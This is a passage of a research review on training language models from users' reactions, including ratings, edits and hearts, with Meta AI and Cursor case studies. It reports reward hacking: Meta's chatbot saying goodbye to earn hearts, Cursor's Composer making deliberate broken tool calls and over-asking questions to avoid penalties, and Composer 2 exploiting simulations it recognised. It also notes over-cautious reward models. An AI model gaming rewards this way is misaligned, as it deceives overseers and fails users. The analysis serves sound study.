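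In 200 steps, the policies moved only about a quarter as far as the exact KL-penalised solution would imply. The three-answer table likewise shows end-point probabilities, which a real run may never reach.

Forecasting whether a repair reduces over-optimisation was harder. Wang and colleagues measured the gap between the proxy reward and a gold reward taken from two stronger reward models. Over steps 20 to 30, the rank correlation between their forecast and the observed ranking of the six repairs was 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. By steps 160 to 200 it was −0.77, so the repairs forecast to do best mostly did worst. The observed ranking had also reversed since the early steps, so a short trial run would have misled developers just as badly.

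The likely cause is that the covariance changes as the policy does. The policy moved furthest after edits that reduced the reward for headings, a feature it was already using heavily. In a follow-up test of such an edit, the researchers recalculated the covariance after 400 steps. It had doubled in one setting and changed sign in another.

Replacing the reward model with a better one gave steadier results. Wang and colleagues tried three replacements, trained on 20,000 or 80,000 comparisons instead of the original 3,000. Each narrowed the gap and raised the gold reward early on, as predicted. Their ranking was the same at step 200. All three also made the answers longer and more heavily formatted.

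These experiments used a single small policy, and the explanation for the reversal came from unplanned analyses. The researchers recommend recalculating the covariance at a checkpoint during training and tracking how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

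## What user feedback measures and how models are trained on it

Fresh human judgements can slow over-optimisation, but developers have to pay for thousands of them, whereas users of a deployed assistant react to its answers for free. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that users' reactions are also more authentic, because users have a task to finish and comment on what went wrong with it, while annotators judge isolated prompts by their own rules of thumb.

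### Paid annotators and users

Paid annotators follow instructions and usually compare two answers to the same prompt, while users usually see one answer and judge it by whatever standard they like. A rating of one answer doesn't show whether another would have been better, and it depends on the difficulty of the task as well as the quality of the answer. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that positive feedback is much easier to earn on a simple mathematics problem than on a hard programming task.

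Users know some things that annotators have to guess. For example, a parent who asks for an account of the moon landing for their six-year-old can see whether the child follows it. But people often ask about things they can't check themselves. If the account contains a factual error, the parent may not notice it, whereas an annotator instructed to check facts might.

Users also far outnumber annotators, and the added variety seems to help. In *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), reward models did better when the same amount of data came from ten times as many users.

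Users choose when to give feedback, unlike annotators, who judge whatever their employer gives them. In an invented example, 1,000 people read answer A and 700 are satisfied. If 1% of the satisfied readers and 10% of the others leave a rating, A gets 7 thumbs up and 30 thumbs down, an approval rate of 19%. Answers would still be ranked correctly if these response rates were the same for every answer. But suppose answer B satisfies only 600 of 1,000 readers, and is so warm that 3% of the satisfied readers rate it, while the rate for the others stays at 10%. B gets 18 thumbs up and 40 thumbs down, an approval rate of 31%, and looks better than A.

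### Ratings and behaviour

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records a person's overall verdict on an answer but not the reason for it. In an example from Luo and colleagues, a correct but repetitive answer and a compact one full of typing errors might both score 0.8. People may also give a thumbs-up just to be polite. They usually rate an answer soon after reading it, and the rating can't reflect consequences that appear later, such as a penalty for following bad tax advice.

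Behaviour is less affected by politeness. A programmer who keeps a suggested line of code probably found it useful, and one who rewrites it shows what they wanted instead. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used such edits to train CodeBuddy, Tencent's code-completion tool, which suggests code for the gap at the programmer's cursor. The system records the text on either side of the gap, waits until the programmer moves on, and treats the code then in the gap as the right answer. A larger language model cuts this code down to the length of one suggestion, and further checks remove passwords, malicious code and syntax errors. The completion model then trains on the result with the ordinary SFT loss, so the programmer takes the place of the teacher in distillation.

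The tool should sometimes suggest nothing, so the training data also included empty examples. With 50,000 examples in total, one empty example for every ten others worked best. A higher share made the tool withhold suggestions too often.

Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent Cloud's programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The share of all code that came from the tool also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, which suggests that the gain didn't come just from limiting the tool to easy suggestions. These are the company's own figures. The team also kept changing its filters and data mixture during those months, so the figures don't show how much each change contributed. Dong and colleagues warn that the code a programmer leaves behind may be a quick workaround rather than the best solution. It may also contain an undetected security flaw.

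Silence is the hardest behaviour to interpret, because a user who leaves after one answer may have got what they needed or may have given up. About 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations in the WildFeedback dataset end after the first answer, even though Shi and colleagues assembled it in 2024 by selecting conversations that seemed to contain feedback.

### Follow-up messages

A user's next message can explain what was wrong with an answer. Most research on such messages uses WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT models. Its users got free access in exchange for letting researchers keep the logs.

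Estimates of how much feedback WildChat contains vary widely. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, Peng and colleagues classed 17% as negative feedback, 1% as positive and 82% as neither. Jin and colleagues also counted messages that only refined or clarified a request, and by their figures, about 38% of follow-ups contained feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi labelled 34 conversations by hand for *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) and found feedback in 165 of 179 follow-ups (92%). Their conversations were longer than average, and feedback is more common late in a conversation, but much of the difference must come from what each team counted as feedback.

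Researchers can disagree about whether a given message is positive or negative feedback. Peng and colleagues treated a relevant follow-up question as mildly positive because it suggests that the user is engaged, while Liu and colleagues treated a request for missing information as negative because the first answer should have included it.

Language models usually classify the messages, and they can miss a lot of feedback. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Peng and colleagues used a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, then checked a sample of its positive and negative labels by hand and found few errors.

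Users rarely praise a model's answers, and they sometimes praise answers it shouldn't have given. Liu and colleagues found that prompts whose answers users praised were slightly more toxic than random prompts. When they read the conversations, they saw users praising the model for complying with inappropriate requests. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of conversations from a site where people test models against each other, some users praised answers to encourage the model to do something harmful. Training on all praise would make such answers more likely.

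### KTO for single ratings

DPO needs two answers to the same prompt, but a thumbs-up rates only one. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO; Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains a model on single answers marked good or bad. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

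KTO starts with the same log-ratio as DPO, $r=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, and compares it with a reference point $z_0$, the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. The value of an answer is

$$v=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(r-z_0)) & \text{if a person marked it good}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0-r)) & \text{if a person marked it bad}\end{cases}$$

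and training raises the average value. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much good and bad answers count.

In the earlier example, the reference model gives a plain and an encyclopaedic account of the moon landing a probability of one half each. Suppose one user likes the plain account, another dislikes the encyclopaedic one, and $\beta$ and both weights are 1. Each answer starts with a value of 0.5. If training raises the plain account's probability to 73%, its log-ratio is 0.38 and $z_0$ is 0.11, so its value rises to 0.57. The encyclopaedic account's log-ratio falls to −0.62, which raises its value to 0.68. The two users don't have to see the same pair of answers.

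The reference point $z_0$ discourages changes that shift the policy's behaviour everywhere. If such a change makes a good answer more likely, it also raises $z_0$, which cancels much of the gain. Calculating $z_0$ exactly would mean sampling many new answers, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt and averaging the log-ratios.

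DPO gives the largest updates to pairs that its implied rewards rank wrongly. In KTO, the update instead shrinks when $r$ is far from $z_0$ in either direction. At $\beta(r-z_0)=-5$, it is about 38 times smaller than at zero. This protects the policy from mistaken ratings, but it can also keep the policy from learning difficult but correct lessons.

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. On one set of school mathematics problems, replacing DPO with KTO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 40.0% to 53.5%. On another model of that size, KTO still beat DPO after the researchers removed 90% of the good answers. They recommend choosing the weights so that all the good answers together count 1 to 1.5 times as much as all the bad ones. With WildChat's ratio of 17 negative messages to 1 positive, each positive message would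 count 17 to 25 times as much as a negative one, even if it praised a harmful answer.

The researchers made the ratings for these experiments from stored comparisons, not from product feedback. They marked each winner as good and each loser as bad, although a winner can be a poor answer. In a test closer to real ratings, they kept only one answer per prompt. GPT-4 preferred the KTO model's output to the reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the DPO model. The difference was within the margin of error, and KTO used 72% less data.

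### WildReward

A reward model can also learn from users' reactions and then score answers that no user has seen. Peng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b sort WildChat replies into five levels of satisfaction. They dropped the neutral level, which left about 186,000 examples with labels from 1 (rejection) to 4 (clear satisfaction). They then trained reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to estimate the probability that an answer's label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The reward is

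$$R=1+\sum_{k=1}^{3}P(\text{label}>k)$$

If the three probabilities are 0.95, 0.60 and 0.10, the reward is 2.65. This method uses the order of the labels without assuming that they are equally far apart. It also gives scores that developers can compare across prompts, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not require. On held-out WildChat data, the model was clearly better than conventional reward models at separating answers users had accepted from those they had rejected. The test gave the model an advantage because it used the same kind of labels as the model's training data.

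The 8-billion-parameter version had mixed results on standard tests of reward models. It scored 69.7% on a set designed to catch reward models that favour length and style over accuracy, while the best conventional model scored 62.8%. On the older RewardBench, it scored 86.0%, where the best score was 95.1%.

Two filters changed the labels. One relabelled neutral replies as positive if they were close to a positive reply on a similar topic, adding about 12,310 examples. The other corrected about 572 cases, or 0.3% of the data, in which a user had complained about a justified refusal. With this second filter, the 4-billion-parameter reward model ranked the refusal above the harmful answer in 90.4% of test cases, compared with 28.5% without it. But it ranked the helpful answer to a harmless prompt higher in only 72.0% of cases with the filter, compared with 97.0% without it. The filter therefore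 seems to have made the reward model more cautious in general, as well as better at recognising harmful requests.

Peng and colleagues then used the larger reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on 20,000 prompts. When the policy wrote new answers during training, its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1% to 62.6%, compared with 60.4% using a conventional reward model. With answers written in advance, WildReward raised the score only to 58.6%. The researchers call the version with new answers "online DPO", but its user reactions all came from stored conversations.

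### Rewrites and personas

A complaint often contains enough detail to produce a better answer. Jin and colleagues use this in Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI), which has two versions. In the first, a model uses the user's complaint to rewrite its earlier answer. DPO training then uses the rewrite as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one.

The second version uses requests that drew no useful reply. A language model summarises each user's past conversations as a persona, such as someone who likes statistics and short answers. The policy generates 64 answers to each request, and a reward model scores them using the persona. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a training pair. In both versions, the policy's input also includes the persona during training, so it can learn to adapt its answers to different users. Of 5,000 users whose preferences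 the researchers examined, 50% wanted detailed answers and 36% wanted concise ones, so a single average style would disappoint many of them.

For the main test, OpenAI's o3 model read a user's earlier conversations and judged whether that user would prefer a new answer or ChatGPT's original one.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Win rate against ChatGPT's original answers |
|---|---|
| No further training | 32.5% |
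| Rewrites that ignore the user's complaint | 46.3% |
| Rewrites guided by the complaint | 52.0% |
| Reward model without personas | 47.9% |
| Reward model with personas | 51.3% |

Users' comments and personas helped, but most of the improvement came without them. In a smaller test with ten human judges, both versions of RLHI beat the original Llama model more than 70% of the time.

The first version also depended heavily on filtering. Jin and colleagues discarded low-quality prompts and rewrites that the reward model scored below the original answer. In their comparison, the win rate rose by 23.4 points with these filters and by 2.5 without them. The reward model was a conventional one trained on preference pairs, so RLHI supplements that kind of training.

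Another weakness of the training data was that users were complaining about answers the model in training had not written. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the researchers had kept the users' messages and had Llama write new answers to fit around them. In a separate test on mathematics and science, simulated users pointed out which step of a solution was wrong without correcting it. Training on the revised solutions raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%.

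### Hindsight self-distillation

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, published a method in March 2026 that needs no rating, reward model or rewrite. The model reads the user's reply, then calculates how likely it would now be to write each token of its original answer. If $o$ is the reply, the advantage of token $y_t$ is

$$A_t=\log\pi(y_t\mid x,\,o,\,y_{<t})-\log\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

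This is the reward from on-policy distillation, except that the teacher is the same model with the user's reply in its context. Learning from users can therefore be a form of distillation that doesn't use a single score for the whole answer.

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The model says yes but adds an explanation, and the user complains. If the comma after "yes" had a probability of 0.6 at first and 0.02 once the model has read the complaint, its advantage is ln(0.02/0.6) ≈ −3.4, so training makes the explanation less likely. The probability of "yes" hardly changes. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer, including the correct "yes".

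When the next message is about something else, the advantages are close to zero, so the method automatically ignores many irrelevant replies. But the method depends on how the model interprets a reply. If a user wrongly insists that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the model accepts the claim, training will make "Canberra" less likely.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on about 50,000 exchanges from WildFeedback. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model improved by 0.8 to 2.6 points on all five main tests. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 37.9% to 46.1% on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares answers with a baseline model's, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on difficult mathematics and programming prompts. The two Olmo models had mostly small gains.

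The stored answers came from older ChatGPT models. Ordinary SFT on them cut the 4-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval score to 18.9%, so the model's gains from feedback training did not come from copying those answers. Choosing conversations with clear feedback also helped. When trained on a random sample of WildChat, the larger Qwen model gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and lost 0.6 on the difficult prompts. When trained on WildFeedback, it gained 2.6 points on AlpacaEval.

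Luo and colleagues use another method that avoids scalar rewards. They place the feedback before the prompt and train the model by SFT to produce the answer that received it. The trained model is then more likely to produce answers that would earn good feedback when asked for them. They report that this method matches or beats strong score-based methods.

### When feedback is too noisy to help

Liu and colleagues were less successful at using what users said. They had a stronger model write new answers to prompts whose original answers had drawn complaints, with and without showing it the complaint. Training on the answers written with the complaint shown helped on short questions written by researchers, but not on WildBench's longer, more complex ones. They also found that simply training a model to give praised answers more often and criticised ones less often can make it worse.

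Their comparison of the new answers suggests that this is because the guided answers suited one user's complaint at the expense of qualities that a reader who hadn't seen the complaint would look for. On LMSYS conversations, a reward model preferred the guided answer to a fresh one 48% of the time when given the complaint, but only 19% of the time without it.

This doesn't directly contradict the RLHI results. Jin and colleagues filtered out poor rewrites, trained with DPO and used a judge that knew the user's history. Liu and colleagues used a stronger model, whose fresh answers may have left little for the complaint to improve. But their results show that the text of a complaint isn't always a better training signal than the fact that the user complained.

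### Separating general corrections from personal requests

A single message can be hard to learn from because it may contain several kinds of feedback. Suppose the parent replies, "There was no dog. Can you put in some dinosaurs, since she loves them? And how far away is Mars?" The first sentence should change how the model answers everyone. The second should affect only some answers, and the third does not concern the earlier answer.

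Li, Pan and colleagues (August 2026) sort feedback into three types in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*. A "Fix" is something every valid answer to the original request must satisfy, a "Spec" chooses among answers that are already valid, and a "Null" gives no reliable direction. On this classification, only Fixes justify changing the model's default behaviour. When they used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to break real users' messages into parts, 19% of the parts were Fixes, 43% were Specs and 38% were Nulls.

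One method trains two small sets of extra weights on top of a frozen model. The first learns only from Fixes, using hindsight self-distillation with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. The second learns from Specs. With the second set, the model reads the request and the first draft, then either leaves the draft alone or recommends a change, which the model makes using the first set. This step changed fewer than 20% of answers on every test set.

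On MemoryBench, where a language model plays the user, the method raised the Qwen model's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while standard hindsight self-distillation reached only 49.6. The gains were smaller with feedback from real users. A 14-billion-parameter Ministral model gained 3.8 points on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and 2.5 points on AlpacaEval. Without training examples of when to leave a draft unchanged, the model's IFEval score fell from 69.7% to 57.6%.

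Simulated users are also much easier to learn from. Li and colleagues had another language model check whether feedback was relevant, specific, useful for finding the fault and possible to act on. Feedback met all four conditions in 97.0% of the simulated tasks but only 50.4% of the real ones. Results from simulated users therefore probably overstate how well a method would work in a product.

### Stored conversations and live use

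None of the experiments with chat models repeatedly updated a deployed assistant on real users' reactions to its latest answers.

| Work | Source of feedback | Repeated updates on reactions to new answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ethayarajh and colleagues | Stored preference data, split into good and bad answers | No |
| Peng and colleagues | Stored WildChat conversations | No |
| Jin and colleagues | Stored WildChat messages and simulated mathematics users | No |
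| Liu and colleagues | Stored WildChat and LMSYS conversations | No |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Stored WildChat conversations and simulated users | With simulated users only |
| Li and colleagues | Stored WildChat conversations and simulated users | Two rounds, with simulated users only |

Dong and colleagues came closest, since they trained on real programmers' edits and measured the effects in a working product. But their main experiments used a fixed set of 50,000 examples, so the results don't show what happens when each update changes the data used for the next one. Meta and Cursor have trained products more directly on users' reactions.

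Stored conversations can't show how users adapt to a model that learns from them. Jin and colleagues expect people to give more feedback once they know it has an effect, and live learning to bring major gains, but did not test either. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested how quickly a model adapts to one simulated user. After 50 exchanges with a user who liked short, casual answers, a separate model rated the updated model's answers better for that user than the original's more than 85% of the time. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new ones. The researchers warn that the method cannot by itself distinguish honest feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

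## Products that train on their users' reactions

Companies were turning users' reactions into training data before most of the experiments on stored conversations. In August 2022 Meta put BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, on a public website where adults in the United States could talk to it and rate its messages. Its developers wanted it to keep improving from these conversations, but *BlenderBot 3* (2022) explains in a footnote that training would run in successive large batches, not online.

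In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) used the data to train an updated version, BlenderBot 3x. The data included more than 353,000 conversations, but about 30% of the participants had tried to trick the chatbot or sent it toxic messages. The ratings were also noisy. Crowdworkers reviewed messages that users had marked as nonsensical and judged 53% of them to be good.

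A reward model trained on users' ratings classified 80.7% of test messages correctly. One trained on only a quarter as many labels from crowdworkers reached 88.8%, though the test favoured it because crowdworkers also supplied the correct answers. Combining the two sources, after removing ratings from unreliable users, raised accuracy only to 89.2%. Human judges rated 94.4% of messages from the finished chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, as good, compared with 85.3% for its predecessor, BlenderBot 3.

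Chai, an app with chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters, trained reward models on its users' behaviour instead of their ratings. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained these models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation and whether they would press a button to get a different reply. The app then used best-of-$n$ sampling to choose among four replies, so the chatbot's weights didn't change. The researchers compared three reward models with a version of the app that had none.

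| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most increased user retention the least. A company that measured only conversation length would have picked the wrong model, even for its own commercial goals. Neither measure shows whether the conversations were good for users.

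### Meta's heart reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta later trained the weights of versions of its Meta AI chatbot on a similar signal, users' heart reactions. Meta reported the results itself, as Cursor did for its products below.

Users of Meta AI can hold a finger on a reply and choose a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers used hearts as a training signal partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to stay. When the share of hearts on someone's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that they were still active in the second week were 8% higher. For the same increase in thumbs-ups, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-downs they were 7% lower. This doesn't show that earning more hearts would make people stay, because someone who already likes the product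 is more likely both to give hearts and to return.

The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart, given up to ten previous turns of the conversation. A random million would have contained only about 1,000 hearts, so they raised the share to 10%. Every reply without a heart counted as a negative example, even though most people who like a reply don't react to it. The reward model scored a reply with a heart higher than one without 85% of the time. It was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals.

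Han and colleagues compared these scores with live behaviour using ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had already A/B tested, meaning it had randomly given users different versions and compared their reactions. They ran each version on the same 10,000 prompts and averaged the reward model's scores. The correlation between those averages and the changes in the rate at which live users gave hearts was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers concluded that Meta could use the score to block any release that would earn fewer hearts.

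That is a strong result for comparing ordinary models, but nobody had optimised those ten versions for hearts. In the moon example, the reward model also ranked ordinary answers well, and failed only after training had made the dog common.

Meta then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. For each prompt, the model generated four answers, and Meta trained it on the highest-scoring one, with a KL penalty. Separate reward models scored helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3). The weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the "moderate" version and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

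| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies to safety test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so the 28% gain means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The gain for the moderate version is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although the same user may have written many of them.

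Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model trained on comparisons has an arbitrary zero point. The drops of 0.07 and 0.25 points are easier to interpret. If the Bradley–Terry formula holds for these scores, Meta's annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the moderate version's about 52% of the time, and to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. These losses are modest, but Meta wouldn't have detected them by counting hearts.

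### Why the model said goodbye

People often give a heart to the last message of a conversation that went well, so in Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as an average message to get one. The reward model learned to score farewells highly even though they hadn't caused the users' satisfaction, and the policy could raise its score by saying goodbye at any point in a conversation.

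In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times and the aggressive version said goodbye at every turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version because they didn't see the moderate one repeat its goodbyes, but the share of replies containing "bye" had almost tripled in the moderate version. In one of their examples from that version, a user greets the chatbot and it replies that it was nice chatting.

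The goodbyes were the most obvious change, but they can explain little of the 28% increase in hearts. If a message containing "bye" still earned twice as many hearts as average, an increase in such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% of replies would raise the heart rate by only about 2%. Most of the increase probably came from the change in tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length stayed nearly the same. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a cheerful tone may be a real improvement. But a cheerful tone can easily earn hearts in other conversations too, whether or not the reply is accurate.

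Meta's remedy was to try several weights and avoid the highest. Han and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. A farewell would then earn a reward when the user was ready to leave, but not in reply to a greeting.

### Cursor Tab

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI models. One of these, Tab, predicts what a programmer will do next and shows a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains how the company trains Tab on users' acceptances and rejections of its suggestions.

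A wrong suggestion distracts the programmer, and sometimes nobody could guess what they will do next, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. One option is a separate filter that hides suggestions with a low estimated chance of acceptance. Cursor instead built the decision into the model's rewards. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If $p$ is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

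$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25$$

The expected reward is positive exactly when $p$, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. A suggestion with a 60% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.35, while one with a 10% chance averages -0.15, so the model does better by not showing it. Cursor could set any other threshold $\tau$ by using a reward of $1-\tau$ for an accepted suggestion and $-\tau$ for a rejected one, which gives an expected reward of $p-\tau$. The real reward also depends on a suggestion's size and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

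The training program then makes rewarded actions more likely and penalised ones less likely, as in the Canberra example. This calculation is valid only for actions sampled from the current policy, so Cursor has to release each checkpoint (a saved version of the model) to users before collecting data for the next update. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting its data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If programmers had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions before, they would now accept about 303 of 790, and rejected suggestions would fall from 700 to 487. So the gain came from removing interruptions, which was the purpose of the threshold. The figures don't show whether the accepted suggestions became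 longer or more useful.

Outsiders have found it hard to repeat this without Cursor's users. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Each request normally gets one suggestion and one reaction, which rules out methods that compare several answers to the same prompt. The developers used a form of PPO without a value function, which makes the updates noisier. They also had too few real users, so another language model scored the suggestions from 0 to 10. The small model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9, compared with 6.5 for a 32-billion-parameter model. These scores show that the training code works, but they don't measure how programmers would react.

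### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is Cursor's larger model for whole programming tasks. It reads files, runs commands and edits code while the programmer supervises. Cursor trains it mainly on simulated tasks, but a user is much harder to simulate accurately than a computer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company added training on live use.

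Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and uses them to update all the model's weights. It then runs the new checkpoint on a set of tests, including CursorBench, its own benchmark of programming tasks, and releases the checkpoint if there are no significant regressions. A cycle takes about five hours.

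Working this fast keeps the data on-policy, or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues say that even then the rewards are noisy and need large batches. Data from an older checkpoint would make training harder and more likely to over-optimise a behaviour, because users would have been reacting to a different model from the one being trained.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. Edits made by the improved version were 2.28% more likely to stay in the programmer's code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. The gains are small, and Cursor's post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The faster responses may explain some of the drop in complaints. When Chai added one second of delay to its chatbots' replies, conversations became 3% shorter, even though the replies were no worse.

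### How Composer avoided bad rewards

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in which Composer learned to avoid a negative reward without doing the task better. The first involved tool calls, which Composer uses to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a negative reward.

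The way training adjusts probabilities could by itself produce these broken calls, which Cursor's engineers describe as deliberate. Suppose, as an invented example, that Composer writes a broken call in 2% of its attempts at very hard tasks, and that nearly all its other attempts fail. Each failure with valid calls makes those calls less likely, while attempts with broken calls are discarded and so don't make broken calls less likely. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the broken calls gain some of what the valid ones lose, and their share grows each round. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

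In the second case, Composer began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so a reply without edits couldn't be penalized for bad code. Programmers often want clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made asking another question worse than making a risky edit. The share of replies containing edits would have fallen sharply if Cursor had not noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward. The post does not give the new formula.

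Like Composer, Tab earns zero for doing nothing, so it avoids any suggestion with an expected reward below zero. This is the intended behaviour for Tab, because a programmer who gets no suggestion just keeps typing. But when a programmer asks Composer to fix a bug, a needless question leaves the bug unfixed and gives them another message to answer. Whether inaction should earn zero therefore depends on how much it inconveniences the user.

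### Whether real users make reward hacking harder

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk, because the model can exploit any part of the system that collects and processes data. They also argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training, because real users who are trying to finish their work will object, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score. If the reward captures what users want, they say, then raising it produces a better model "by definition".

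The last point is true, but it assumes what the company needs to show. Both of Composer's hacks happened with real users. A programmer who received a broken tool call may well have been annoyed, but Cursor discarded the example, so the annoyance had no effect on training. In the second case, the reward did not account for the trouble an unnecessary question causes the user. Engineers found the fall in editing through monitoring and had to repair the reward themselves, because users' reactions had not corrected it.

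Meta's results are even harder to fit with the argument, since the version that hacked its reward most visibly also received the most hearts from real users. Training on new reactions might have stopped the model from answering greetings with goodbyes, because users presumably give such replies few hearts and a retrained reward model could learn that. But it would not have made the replies less cheerful or more accurate, because users were rewarding the cheerfulness and may not have noticed the errors.

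Still, training on live data avoids reward hacks that depend on a simulation. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, said that the model could sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and then used tricks that earned more reward in the simulation. Cursor also reported more reward hacking in Composer 2.5, which it released in May 2026 after training on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it found these problems with automated monitoring tools. Live training allows other hacks, which exploit the way a company records users' reactions, so Cursor needed monitoring for both kinds of training.

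### Meta and Cursor compared

The three systems differ in how soon they receive a reaction, what the user knows when reacting, and how the company checks the result.

| | Meta AI | Cursor Tab | Cursor Composer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main signal | Heart on a reply | Suggestion accepted or rejected | Edits and other responses to the agent's work |
| Time until the reaction | Usually soon after reading | Usually seconds | Within an hour |
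| Time per version or update | One to two days of training | 1.5 to 2 hours | About 5 hours |
| What the user can judge | Whether the reply was pleasing | Whether the code is what they were about to write | Whether the code works and is worth keeping |
| Reported checks | Helpfulness and safety scores, A/B test, reading of replies | Comparison with the previous model | Coding tests before each release, monitoring, A/B test |

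Tab has the fastest feedback and the simplest task. The programmer usually knows what they were about to type, so a rejection is good evidence that the suggestion was wrong. An acceptance is weaker evidence that it was correct, since code that looks right can still contain a bug.

Composer's users can learn more, because they can run the code and see whether it does what they asked. But Cursor says it usually receives their feedback within an hour of an edit. A security flaw or a hard-to-maintain design may take months to appear, after hundreds of further updates to the model. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents work for hours on their own, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

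Users of Meta AI usually have much less evidence for judging a reply. A heart shows that a reply pleased someone at that moment, and in a conversation about a relationship there may be no later test of whether the advice was good. Training the model more quickly on the same kind of evidence would not solve this problem.

Meta's checks measured qualities that heart reactions don't capture, and they revealed the loss of helpfulness. The company could also compare three finished versions before choosing one. Cursor's tests before each release are harder to assess. A coding benchmark can show that a new checkpoint is worse at programming, but a model that asks users too many questions could still do well on tasks with clear instructions. That may be why Cursor found the problem by tracking how often Composer edited code in live use. A company with a five-hour cycle has to choose such measures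 in advance, because its staff can't study every checkpoint at length before the next one replaces it.

### What the large laboratories have disclosed

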